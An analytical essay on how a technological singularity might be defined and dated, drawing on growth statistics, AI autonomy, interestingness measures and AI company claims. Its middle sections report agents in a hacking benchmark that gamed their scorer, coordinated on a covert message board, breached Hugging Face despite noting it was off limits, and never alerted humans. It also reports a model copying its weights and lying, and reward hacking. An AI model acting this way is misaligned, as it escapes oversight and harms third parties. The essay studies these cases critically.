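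New technology also takes time to raise productivity, because companies first have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. The statistics record those costs immediately, so productivity may dip before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Slok thought AI might or might not follow this pattern. The J-curve is hard to use as a defence of AI because a technology that will transform the economy looks the same in its early years as one that won't.

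Some AI improvements never show up in GDP. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the model becomes twice as useful, the price index for chatbots should fall by half. If the index stays flat, real GDP doesn't include the improvement. A free service adds nothing to GDP directly, however much people value it.

Nordhaus tried to estimate how much the statistics miss. He argued that the statistics capture most of the benefit to businesses, which buy 77% of information technology. For example, if free software helps an airline fill its planes, the benefit shows up in the airline's output. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. If the statistics understated the improvement in those products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper limit, they would understate overall growth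 by 0.25 percentage points (he printed 0.025, which is ten times too small).

Nordhaus also estimated the value of free internet use. He assumed that 245 million adults each spent half an hour a day online for personal purposes, and that this was worth $9 an hour more to them than the alternative. That comes to about $400 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. Nordhaus got $135 billion, apparently because he counted a third of online time as personal and applied that share twice. Spread over 20 years, the corrected figure adds 0.1 points to annual growth. Together, the two corrections are large enough to matter in the debate over whether productivity has slowed, but far too small for growth anywhere near 20% to go unmeasured.

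Progress inside AI companies is harder to see. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, so if AI lets a laboratory make twice as much progress on the same budget, its measured research output doesn't change until customers buy the results. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before. That acceleration would have little effect on GDP at first, apart from the money spent on chips and salaries.

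### Does a change count if output doesn't show it?

The definitions describe the singularity as a break in human history, so if growth is still at its usual 2%, it hasn't happened yet. That also answers the claim that the singularity has begun but the statistics haven't caught up. Nordhaus makes a similar point about computing. Processing has become millions of billions of times faster and cheaper than the quickest human calculators of the nineteenth century, but economists weight each improvement by what people pay for it, and people also want other things, such as someone to change a flat tyre or read their children a bedtime story.

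This reply works well against claims about accelerating change, and it is decisive against claims of an economic singularity, because those are claims about growth. It is weaker if the singularity means superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, since either could begin inside one company. In that case, economic figures can show only that the singularity hasn't yet transformed the economy.

Nordhaus expected people to see the change in the statistics well before capital earned nearly all the income. That is reasonable in his simulation, because capital's share rises for decades before growth explodes. But if AI improved mainly through software, on computers that companies already owned, most of his indicators would start to change only after those companies had begun to sell the results.

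## Is it the point where AI acts more independently than people?

Economic statistics measure how much work machines do, but not who decides what they work on. A company could automate nearly every job and still set all the goals itself, and an AI system that set its own goals might add nothing to output. Some people therefore place the singularity at the point where AI acts more independently than people do.

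None of the nine meanings in Sandberg's survey defines the singularity as the point where AI acts more independently than people. An outline on futurist David Wood's blog, dw2blog, comes close. It describes the technological singularity as the "Loss of Human Decision Power", when superintelligent AI makes all the key decisions about the future. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, gave a version that is easier to test. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says that part of the singularity would be people losing control of AI, and the other part would be AI "setting its own goals and intents and the ability to self-sustain".

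Either Wood's condition or Jackson's could be met without the other. People might hand every important decision to AI systems that pursue only the goals people gave them. Or one AI system might pursue its own goals on a few stolen servers while governments carried on as before.

### Goals, help and survival

An independent system might choose its own goals, work without human help, or secure the means to keep running. Older technology already does some of this. A computer worm, for example, copies itself between machines without anyone's permission, but its programmer decided what it would do. A definition meant to identify something new therefore has to require all three, and each has to be measured separately.

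Choosing goals is the hardest to measure because goals come in levels. An agent fixing a program decides which file to open first, and today's agents make such choices constantly. Deciding which program to fix is a larger choice, and deciding to do something other than programming is larger still. An observer could leave out the small choices by sampling an AI system's runs and counting how often it pursues an aim that isn't in its instructions and doesn't help to carry them out.

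Most of the available evidence concerns odd behaviours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because its training had rewarded this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) repeats OpenAI's explanation for why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI had built a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. No user had asked for either behaviour, but both look more like habits than goals, since a system with a goal would plan ahead and try another way if something stopped it.

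People still make the larger choices at AI companies. OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of a human researcher, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company delegates, and that people still decide what needs doing. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions with less human input, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says this system would still work under human supervision, so it would choose questions within a purpose that the company had set.

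Working without help is easier to measure, by counting how often a person has to step in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeed at about 35% of such tasks, the rate OpenAI gave for October, they complete fewer than 18% on their own.

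METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take human experts. People often treat it as a measure of how long the system can work unsupervised. Nolan (2026), for example, in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, describes METR as assessing how long a model can work autonomously. But an AI system might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes an expert 12 hours. A simple program that checks a price every hour could run unsupervised for a year, although each check would take a person less than a minute. An observer therefore has to measure the length of unsupervised runs separately.

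An AI system that tried to keep running against its owner's wishes would have to copy its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), find computers to run them on, pay for the computers and avoid being shut down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that AI models' success rates on its tests of self-replication skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and completing separate steps is much easier than completing the whole sequence. If a system had a 60% chance at each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

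These tests also measure whether a system can replicate, not whether it will try to. Nolan describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights to another server and then lied about it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the experiment and had strongly instructed the model to pursue a goal, so its attempt to survive served a goal people had given it.

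### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a target program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation.

Some of the agents ended up breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why, written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. It traces the attack to tasks that nobody could have solved. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks, the target can't be broken into through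 the intended weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents still spent days trying to fool the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how it worked.

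The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
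| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. Still, an interest in the scorer is so common in the table that it would take many errors to change that result. The figure for helping others is less reliable because a few errors could easily change it.

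Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and carried on anyway. One of them reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Early reports had suggested that the models didn't realise they were doing anything wrong, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not even have considered it cheating. A few agents held back, including one that refused to join because the activity was malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

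### Pursuing a score or escaping control?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan that the models had found an unexpected way to pursue the goal people set, but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Researchers call this *reward hacking*, getting a good score by gaming the test instead of doing the task. Jackson also thought the models were only trying to complete a human assignment, and added that OpenAI could still shut them down. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, disagreed. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes his view that AI had already "slipped from our control".

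All three spoke in July, before the METR and Redwood investigation. The investigation's table of motives supports Ó hÉigeartaigh, since nearly every agent sought something that might help it pass the test. But it's less clear that passing was the goal people had set. The agents were told to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent trying to follow these instructions would have reported that its task was impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

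Astral Codex Ten offers an explanation that fits both facts. Training an AI system on coding, hacking and other tasks rewards it for succeeding, so it learns to pursue success in general, including in ways its instructions forbid. On this view, the agents' goal came from OpenAI's training, not its instructions. The post argues that "it only did what it was told" is therefore no comfort, because misalignment was always likely to work this way. The investigation can't confirm this explanation because it didn't cover how the behaviour arose during training. However, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that, according to OpenAI's later technical report, the behaviour emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack.

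To learn more about the scorer, some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs and could help only the other agents. One agent with a large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed that seeing the calculated flag had already ruined its chance of passing, so it may have thought it was giving up little. Others shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

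This is the incident's best evidence that agents pursued a goal nobody had assigned, because the instructions didn't mention helping other agents. But there are two more ordinary explanations. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to that coordinator. Those nine were taking goals from another AI agent, as an employee takes them from an employer.

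Barrat's claim is about control, which is separate from where the goals came from. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents misbehaved but were not rogue in this sense. Most of the important ones stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI could still identify the model and cut off access to it.

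But OpenAI could stop the agents only once it knew what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have discovered several days later that its own agents were responsible. So Barrat is right that nobody was controlling the agents during the attack, though people hadn't lost the ability to control them, as Jackson rightly says. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which seems a better description than "the singularity" or "just completing a task".

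The agents in the incident met each part of the definition to a different degree. They worked for days without human help and chose many of their own intermediate goals, and perhaps a few goals that went beyond the test. They did least to secure their own survival. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with more budget left, so the project could outlast any single agent, but the project still depended on computers that people could switch off.

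### Can a machine have goals of its own?

Some critics think AI could not meet this definition under any reading because it has no goals of its own. Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto economist quoted by Shivam, says that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the humans who set their objectives. Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the language model in an agent doesn't hold a goal internally. They say software stores the goal outside the model and feeds it back in at every step, and that nothing happens without that loop and a prompt.

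Agrawal's argument about origins seems too broad. If a goal can't belong to whoever got it from somewhere else, people have very few goals of their own. They didn't choose to be hungry or to care about their children, and they pick up many of their ambitions from parents and teachers. Humans can also cause an AI to have a purpose without intending it. For example, OpenAI caused ChatGPT's interest in goblins but didn't set goblins as an objective.

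Riemer and Peter are right about the loop. It matters for survival because a system that stops whenever its operator stops calling it can't sustain itself. It matters less for whether the system has goals, since someone who forgets everything overnight and relies on a written list each morning still has the goals on the list. The loop also can't be the source of everything an agent does. No prompt mentioned goblins, so that tendency must have been in the trained model.

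A more direct reply defines goals by behaviour, without using the word "want". An observer can say that a system has a goal if it reaches the same result from different starting points and finds another route when one is blocked. The July agents passed this test. Hugging Face's investigation, as Shivam reports it, counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days and found that the agents changed tactics whenever they were blocked.

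A chess program also passes this test, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, so passing doesn't show that a goal is the system's own. An observer could check that by changing the instructions. If the behaviour changes with them, the goal was assigned. If the system keeps pursuing the old result after someone with authority has told it to stop, or pursues a result nobody requested, the goal is its own in the sense that matters for control. The agents in July met part of this condition, because they kept pursuing a passing score by methods their instructions ruled out. Nobody told them to stop during the attack, so the attack doesn't show whether they would have stopped.

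The behavioural test doesn't measure whether a machine feels desire. If that is all Agrawal means, he may be right, but people could still lose control of a machine that feels nothing. The test also doesn't resolve Riemer and Peter's practical worry that calling the agents "rogue" blames the technology and excuses OpenAI, whose security was poor. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, so a company can accept that its agents pursued the wrong goal and still be to blame for training them and releasing them into a weak test environment.

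### Which people?

People differ enormously in how independent they are, so "more independently than people" does not set a single threshold. A warehouse worker may have almost no choice of task, while a novelist may choose all of theirs. OpenAI calls its current system a research "intern", which compares it with some of the least independent people in a laboratory. An AI system could choose its tasks more freely than most employees but less freely than the company's founder.

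A fair comparison would give AI systems and people the same jobs and measure both in the same way. A human researcher working on a task of four to eight hours may also ask a colleague for help or have a manager correct the plan. If researchers had such help on 60% of the tasks they completed, an AI system that needed help on 55% would be slightly more independent by this measure, but if they had it on only 10%, the system would be far less independent. OpenAI's "more than half" therefore can't show by itself whether its agents are more or less independent than people.

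An AI system's ability to survive on its own should also be compared with how people actually live. Hardly anyone grows their own food or generates their own electricity. Most adults earn money and buy what they need, so a comparable AI system would have to earn enough to rent its computers, but humans could still run the data centre. Those costs could be large. The METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 of AI services, which OpenAI provided free, in six days just to analyse the July attack.

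People also have legal protection against being switched off or copied. A government could give AI systems some of the same protection, for instance by letting them own money and sign contracts for computing power. This would make them more independent without changing their abilities. Independence depends partly on what others allow, so AI could reach human levels of independence through changes in the rules as well as through better technology.

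The number of human interventions has the same problem. It can fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because people stop checking. During the attack on Hugging Face, there were almost no human interventions because hardly anyone knew the attack was happening.

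## Is it the point where AI does more interesting things than people?

An AI system can be independent without doing anything interesting. A program could print random numbers for a year without help, but nobody would call that the start of a new era. Some people seem to look instead for the point where machines do more interesting things than people. In early 2026, AI agents on a new forum called Moltbook appeared to found a religion and invent a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity". Musk was reacting to what the agents had written rather than to a test score or a growth rate.

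Few writers have proposed this as a formal definition. To use it to date the singularity, someone would have to decide what makes work interesting, and to whom.

### Interest as learning

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data is interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is getting better at compressing it. Compressing data means using a pattern in it to describe it in fewer bits. Interest is the rate at which the description shrinks, so over one day

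interest = bits needed in the morning − bits needed in the evening

Of three 1,000-bit sequences, the first is all zeros and the second records coin tosses. The third begins 0110100110010110 and follows a simple rule, which starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of everything so far with each bit flipped (0, 01, 0110, 01101001).

An observer who doesn't know this rule at first has to store all 1,000 bits of the third sequence. Then she notices that when she splits it into pairs, every pair is 01 or 10, so she only needs to store the first digit of each. Later she sees that those first digits spell out the original sequence again, which leads her to the rule. The figures below are rough.

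| Sequence | Bits needed on day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patterned | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

Only the patterned sequence is ever interesting, because only its description gets shorter. Schmidhuber's own examples of boring input are a camera's view of a dark room and a screen of white noise. Neither allows any further progress, even though traditional information theory treats the noise as full of surprise.

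By day 4 the patterned sequence is boring too. Interest in this sense depends on who is looking and when, because the sequence would have been boring from the start to someone who already knew the rule and would always look like noise to someone who never spotted the pairs.

Schmidhuber uses the word "discovery" only for an unusually large reduction in the length of a description. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but it shortens the description of every falling object that anyone has observed.

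By this account, AI would become more interesting than people once people saved more bits by studying AI's work than by studying each other's. Nobody can measure those savings in a human brain. The measure also leaves out usefulness, since a vaccine made by a standard method may save many lives even if people learn little from it. And because interest fades once people have learned the pattern, AI could pass this test one year and fail it the next without getting any worse.

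### Novelty that an observer can learn from

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a related property for systems that keep producing things. A system is *open-ended* for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The paper's example is a student who reads another laboratory's papers and tries to predict the later ones. The next table gives invented figures for the student's prediction errors.

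| Papers read so far | Error on paper 40 | Error on paper 50 | Error on paper 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The papers are novel because the errors grow along each row, so whatever the student knows now, there is always a later paper that is harder to predict. They are learnable because the errors shrink down each column, so reading more of the earlier papers makes any later one easier to predict. A television showing random noise soon stops being novel, because a viewer learns the odds and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, each change is new, but watching the earlier kinds doesn't help the viewer predict the next.

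Hughes and colleagues also give a version of their definition in terms of compression, which they think is probably equivalent. This version is close to Schmidhuber's account, but it also requires that the novelty not run out. One of their examples, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training.

The choice of observer matters as much here as it does for Schmidhuber. AlphaGo was open-ended for professional Go players because it kept finding winning strategies they would rarely have tried, and they improved by studying those strategies. An average player can't work out what to learn from such unusual play, and an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would have nothing to learn from it.

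Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. They thought the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, since developers had trained them on fixed collections of data that an observer could eventually learn to predict. They said regular retraining might change this. Their conclusion about language models now seems outdated given the new mathematical results of 2026, though those results don't show that new ones will keep coming.

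### When people can no longer follow

If AI's output became too hard for people to learn from, it would stop being open-ended for them, however much AI improved. Hughes and colleagues conclude that superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as they can learn to understand it. As AI gets more capable, its work might therefore become more interesting to people at first and then less interesting.

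If a computer confirms a proof that no human can follow, people learn that the statement is true, which is one bit of information, along with whatever follows from it. A proof they can follow might also teach them a method that works on other problems. Once people could no longer follow AI's results, they would also reach something like Vinge's prediction horizon, because reading all the earlier results would no longer help them predict the next one.

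An AI observer with a better memory could still find the same output interesting. So machines could still find AI's work more interesting than people's after humans had stopped finding it so. Hughes and colleagues put human observers first for safety, because people can't supervise a system whose output they don't understand.

### A language model as judge

People also don't have time to rate everything that AI produces. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model in their place, to help a game-playing agent choose worthwhile tasks to practise. Earlier methods let an agent practise whatever it was improving at, so it could spend its time on endless variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Zhang and colleagues argue that any simple formula for interest has this weakness, because a system can find dull ways to score well. Their objection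 seems to apply to compression progress too, since there are plenty of small patterns to learn.

One experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the AI agent always failed. When the agent practised tasks at random, it learned 3 of the interesting ones. When it chose tasks based on its own progress, it learned 9. When GPT-3 also judged which tasks people would find interesting, the agent learned 14.

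However, the researchers had decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 mostly agreed with them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a later system that invents its own tasks. A model then compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones to check whether it adds something new.

A language model may be an unreliable judge of interestingness for dating a singularity. It learned what counts as interesting from human writing, so it may underrate work unlike anything people have praised before. AI companies could also train their models to score well with the judge, which would bring back the problem that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

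### What could be counted

Other measures rely on how people respond to the work.

| Measure | What to count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | How often specialists say they learned more from AI's work than from people's | Reading takes time, and specialists disagree |
| Citations | Later work that builds on AI's results | They take years to build up, and AI papers can cite each other |
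| Attention | Views, posts and news stories | People also look at fakes and novelties |
| Consequential thinking | How much of the thinking that shapes events AI does | There is no agreed unit |

The answer can depend on whether we compare total citations or average citations per paper. If 722 AI papers get three citations each and one human paper gets 500, AI has more than four times as many citations in total but far fewer per paper.

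The last measure comes from a blogger. *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* places the singularity at the point where AIs do more of the consequential cognitive work than humans do, which is the thinking that determines what people research, build, finance and govern. The blogger thinks this hasn't happened yet and that people will recognise it only in retrospect.

It's hard to say how anyone would add up such work. Suppose an AI system screens a million molecules for a new drug, after a person has chosen the disease and before another person approves the trial. The AI did nearly all of the thinking by volume but made only one of the three decisions. The criterion also measures how consequential work is rather than how interesting it is. Software that sets insurance premiums affects millions of people, but few of them find it interesting.

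### A counterexample that people could learn from

Mathematics is a good place to test these measures because experts can check the results. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post.

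The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints Alpöge's map, which sends (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

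- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to both points.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check those two points in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Shivam quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "It is a big day." Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought it was probably the biggest conjecture that AI had played a significant role in settling.

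Experts judge this result favorably, and it is easy to learn from. But Ramos and colleagues note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. So a person had already picked out the problem as worth solving.

Some of the excitement was also about AI rather than algebra. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that this was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of things to come. A fair comparison with human work would count only interest in the result itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the disproof has already inspired further work, which would be better evidence of interest than the first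 reactions.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough to release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

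OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It withdrew them because a sign error ruined one proof and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that such a check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. So far, only experts in the field can judge that, and they disagree. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects their reactions. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.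 Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Lee's colleague is in the position that Hughes et al. warned about. He cared about the question and had an answer in front of him, but he couldn't learn from it. The only reason may be bad writing, which a better explanation would fix, but a better explanation won't help if the ideas themselves are too hard.

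Infobae also reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the manuscripts are evidence of AI choosing questions that experts wish they had asked, which the Jacobian result doesn't show.

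People also dispute who deserves credit for AI's results. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. If the main idea came from people, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do, so any comparison between human and AI work depends on settling such disputes.

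AI could also make mathematics less interesting for people. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has fully developed (quoted in Willison, 2026). People then get the answer sooner, but may miss the methods they would have invented along the way.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum that only AI agents could join. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and screenshots of their posts spread worldwide. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed by then, and that people could post as any agent.

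Li tried to work out how much of the agents' posting people had directed. The software that runs the agents wakes them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post makes the gaps uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours scores about 1.1.

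Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, the range Li treats as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

Timing is a rough guide to autonomy, because an agent can post irregularly when its server fails, or post regularly while repeating opinions its owner gave it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as "not fully autonomous", because people write the files that determine their opinions and topics. The share of agents with ideas of their own may therefore be well below 15.3%.

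The conversations were also shallow, with nearly 94% of comments replying directly to a post rather than to another comment. A study covered in The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* found that the agents never learned from one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 and then fell more than tenfold. Anyone who used attention to date the singularity would have placed it in early February and later had to retract the claim.

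Claiming that AI is more interesting than people requires comparing the two, and we still don't know how Moltbook compares with a human forum, where many posts are also repetitive and go unanswered. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which studied agents' claims about their identity, lists the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap.

### Could it give a date?

It could be, if someone specified who judges what is interesting and in which field. For example, a panel of mathematicians could read pairs of new results each year, one from people and one from AI, without knowing which was which, and say which had taught them more. The point would be the first year in which they chose the AI's result more than half the time.

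The organisers would have to choose the pairs carefully, because OpenAI published only a selection from about 4,000 problems, and comparing its manuscripts with ordinary human papers would make the model look better than it is. The date would also apply only to mathematics and to that panel. Biologists or novelists might arrive at a different date, and the panel could change its verdict later if AI's proofs became too hard to read. The method therefore could not give a single date for the singularity.

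Interest does capture something that tests of ability leave out. On a test, somebody has already chosen the questions, and a correct answer earns the same mark whether or not anyone learns from it. OpenAI expanded its work on open problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Once models have saturated the tests, the harder task is finding problems worth solving, and models did badly at something similar when METR asked them to design evaluations. If a model did pose some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts, and specialists came to think they were good, no existing score would record it.

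## Could people tell at the time that it had begun?

The results that impressed mathematicians in 2026 also helped persuade several leaders of AI companies that the singularity had begun. None of these leaders stated a criterion that others could check, but each claim implies a definition of the singularity. AI had met some of those definitions but not others.

### What the claims meant

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay doesn't define either term, but much of its argument is about research. Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times as productive as before AI, and he called the use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from an AI updating its own code without human help. If takeoff starts when AI contributes to AI research,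 it had started by June 2025. The essay gives no evidence that AI was driving most of the progress, or that each gain was bringing the next one sooner.

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought new research might support Altman. The AI researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo company Sakana AI had built a "Darwin Gödel Machine", a coding agent that proposes changes to its own code, one at a time. The researchers kept every version that still worked, and the agent could build on any of them. After 80 generations, its score on a common programming test had risen from 20% to 50%. But the agent rewrote only the software around a language model, not the model itself. Its changes still helped when the researchers swapped in a different model, so it had found better ways to use language models.

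Altman went further on 25 July 2026, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment," as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. According to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*, he also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. The two statements are consistent only if the singularity is a long period of accelerating change. That definition has no threshold, so nobody can check whether the singularity had begun by July 2026.

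Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been reached. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's own recent forecast that AI would be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good objection if the singularity means AI taking over its own development, which Altman's forecast puts in the future, but not if it means accelerating change. Roman Yampolskiy rejected the definition based on accelerating change, saying, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

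Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, was more careful when he said on 20 May 2026 that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He also described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His wording implies that the singularity is still ahead but not how far, so the remark is nearly impossible to prove wrong.

Elon Musk has made the claim most often. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) dates his recent run of posts to January 2026, and Marcus found a similar one from 2017. Early in 2026 Musk saw the "very early stages" of the singularity in Moltbook, which suggests he was looking for independent or interesting behaviour. Moltbook was poor evidence for either because people influenced so much of the posting.

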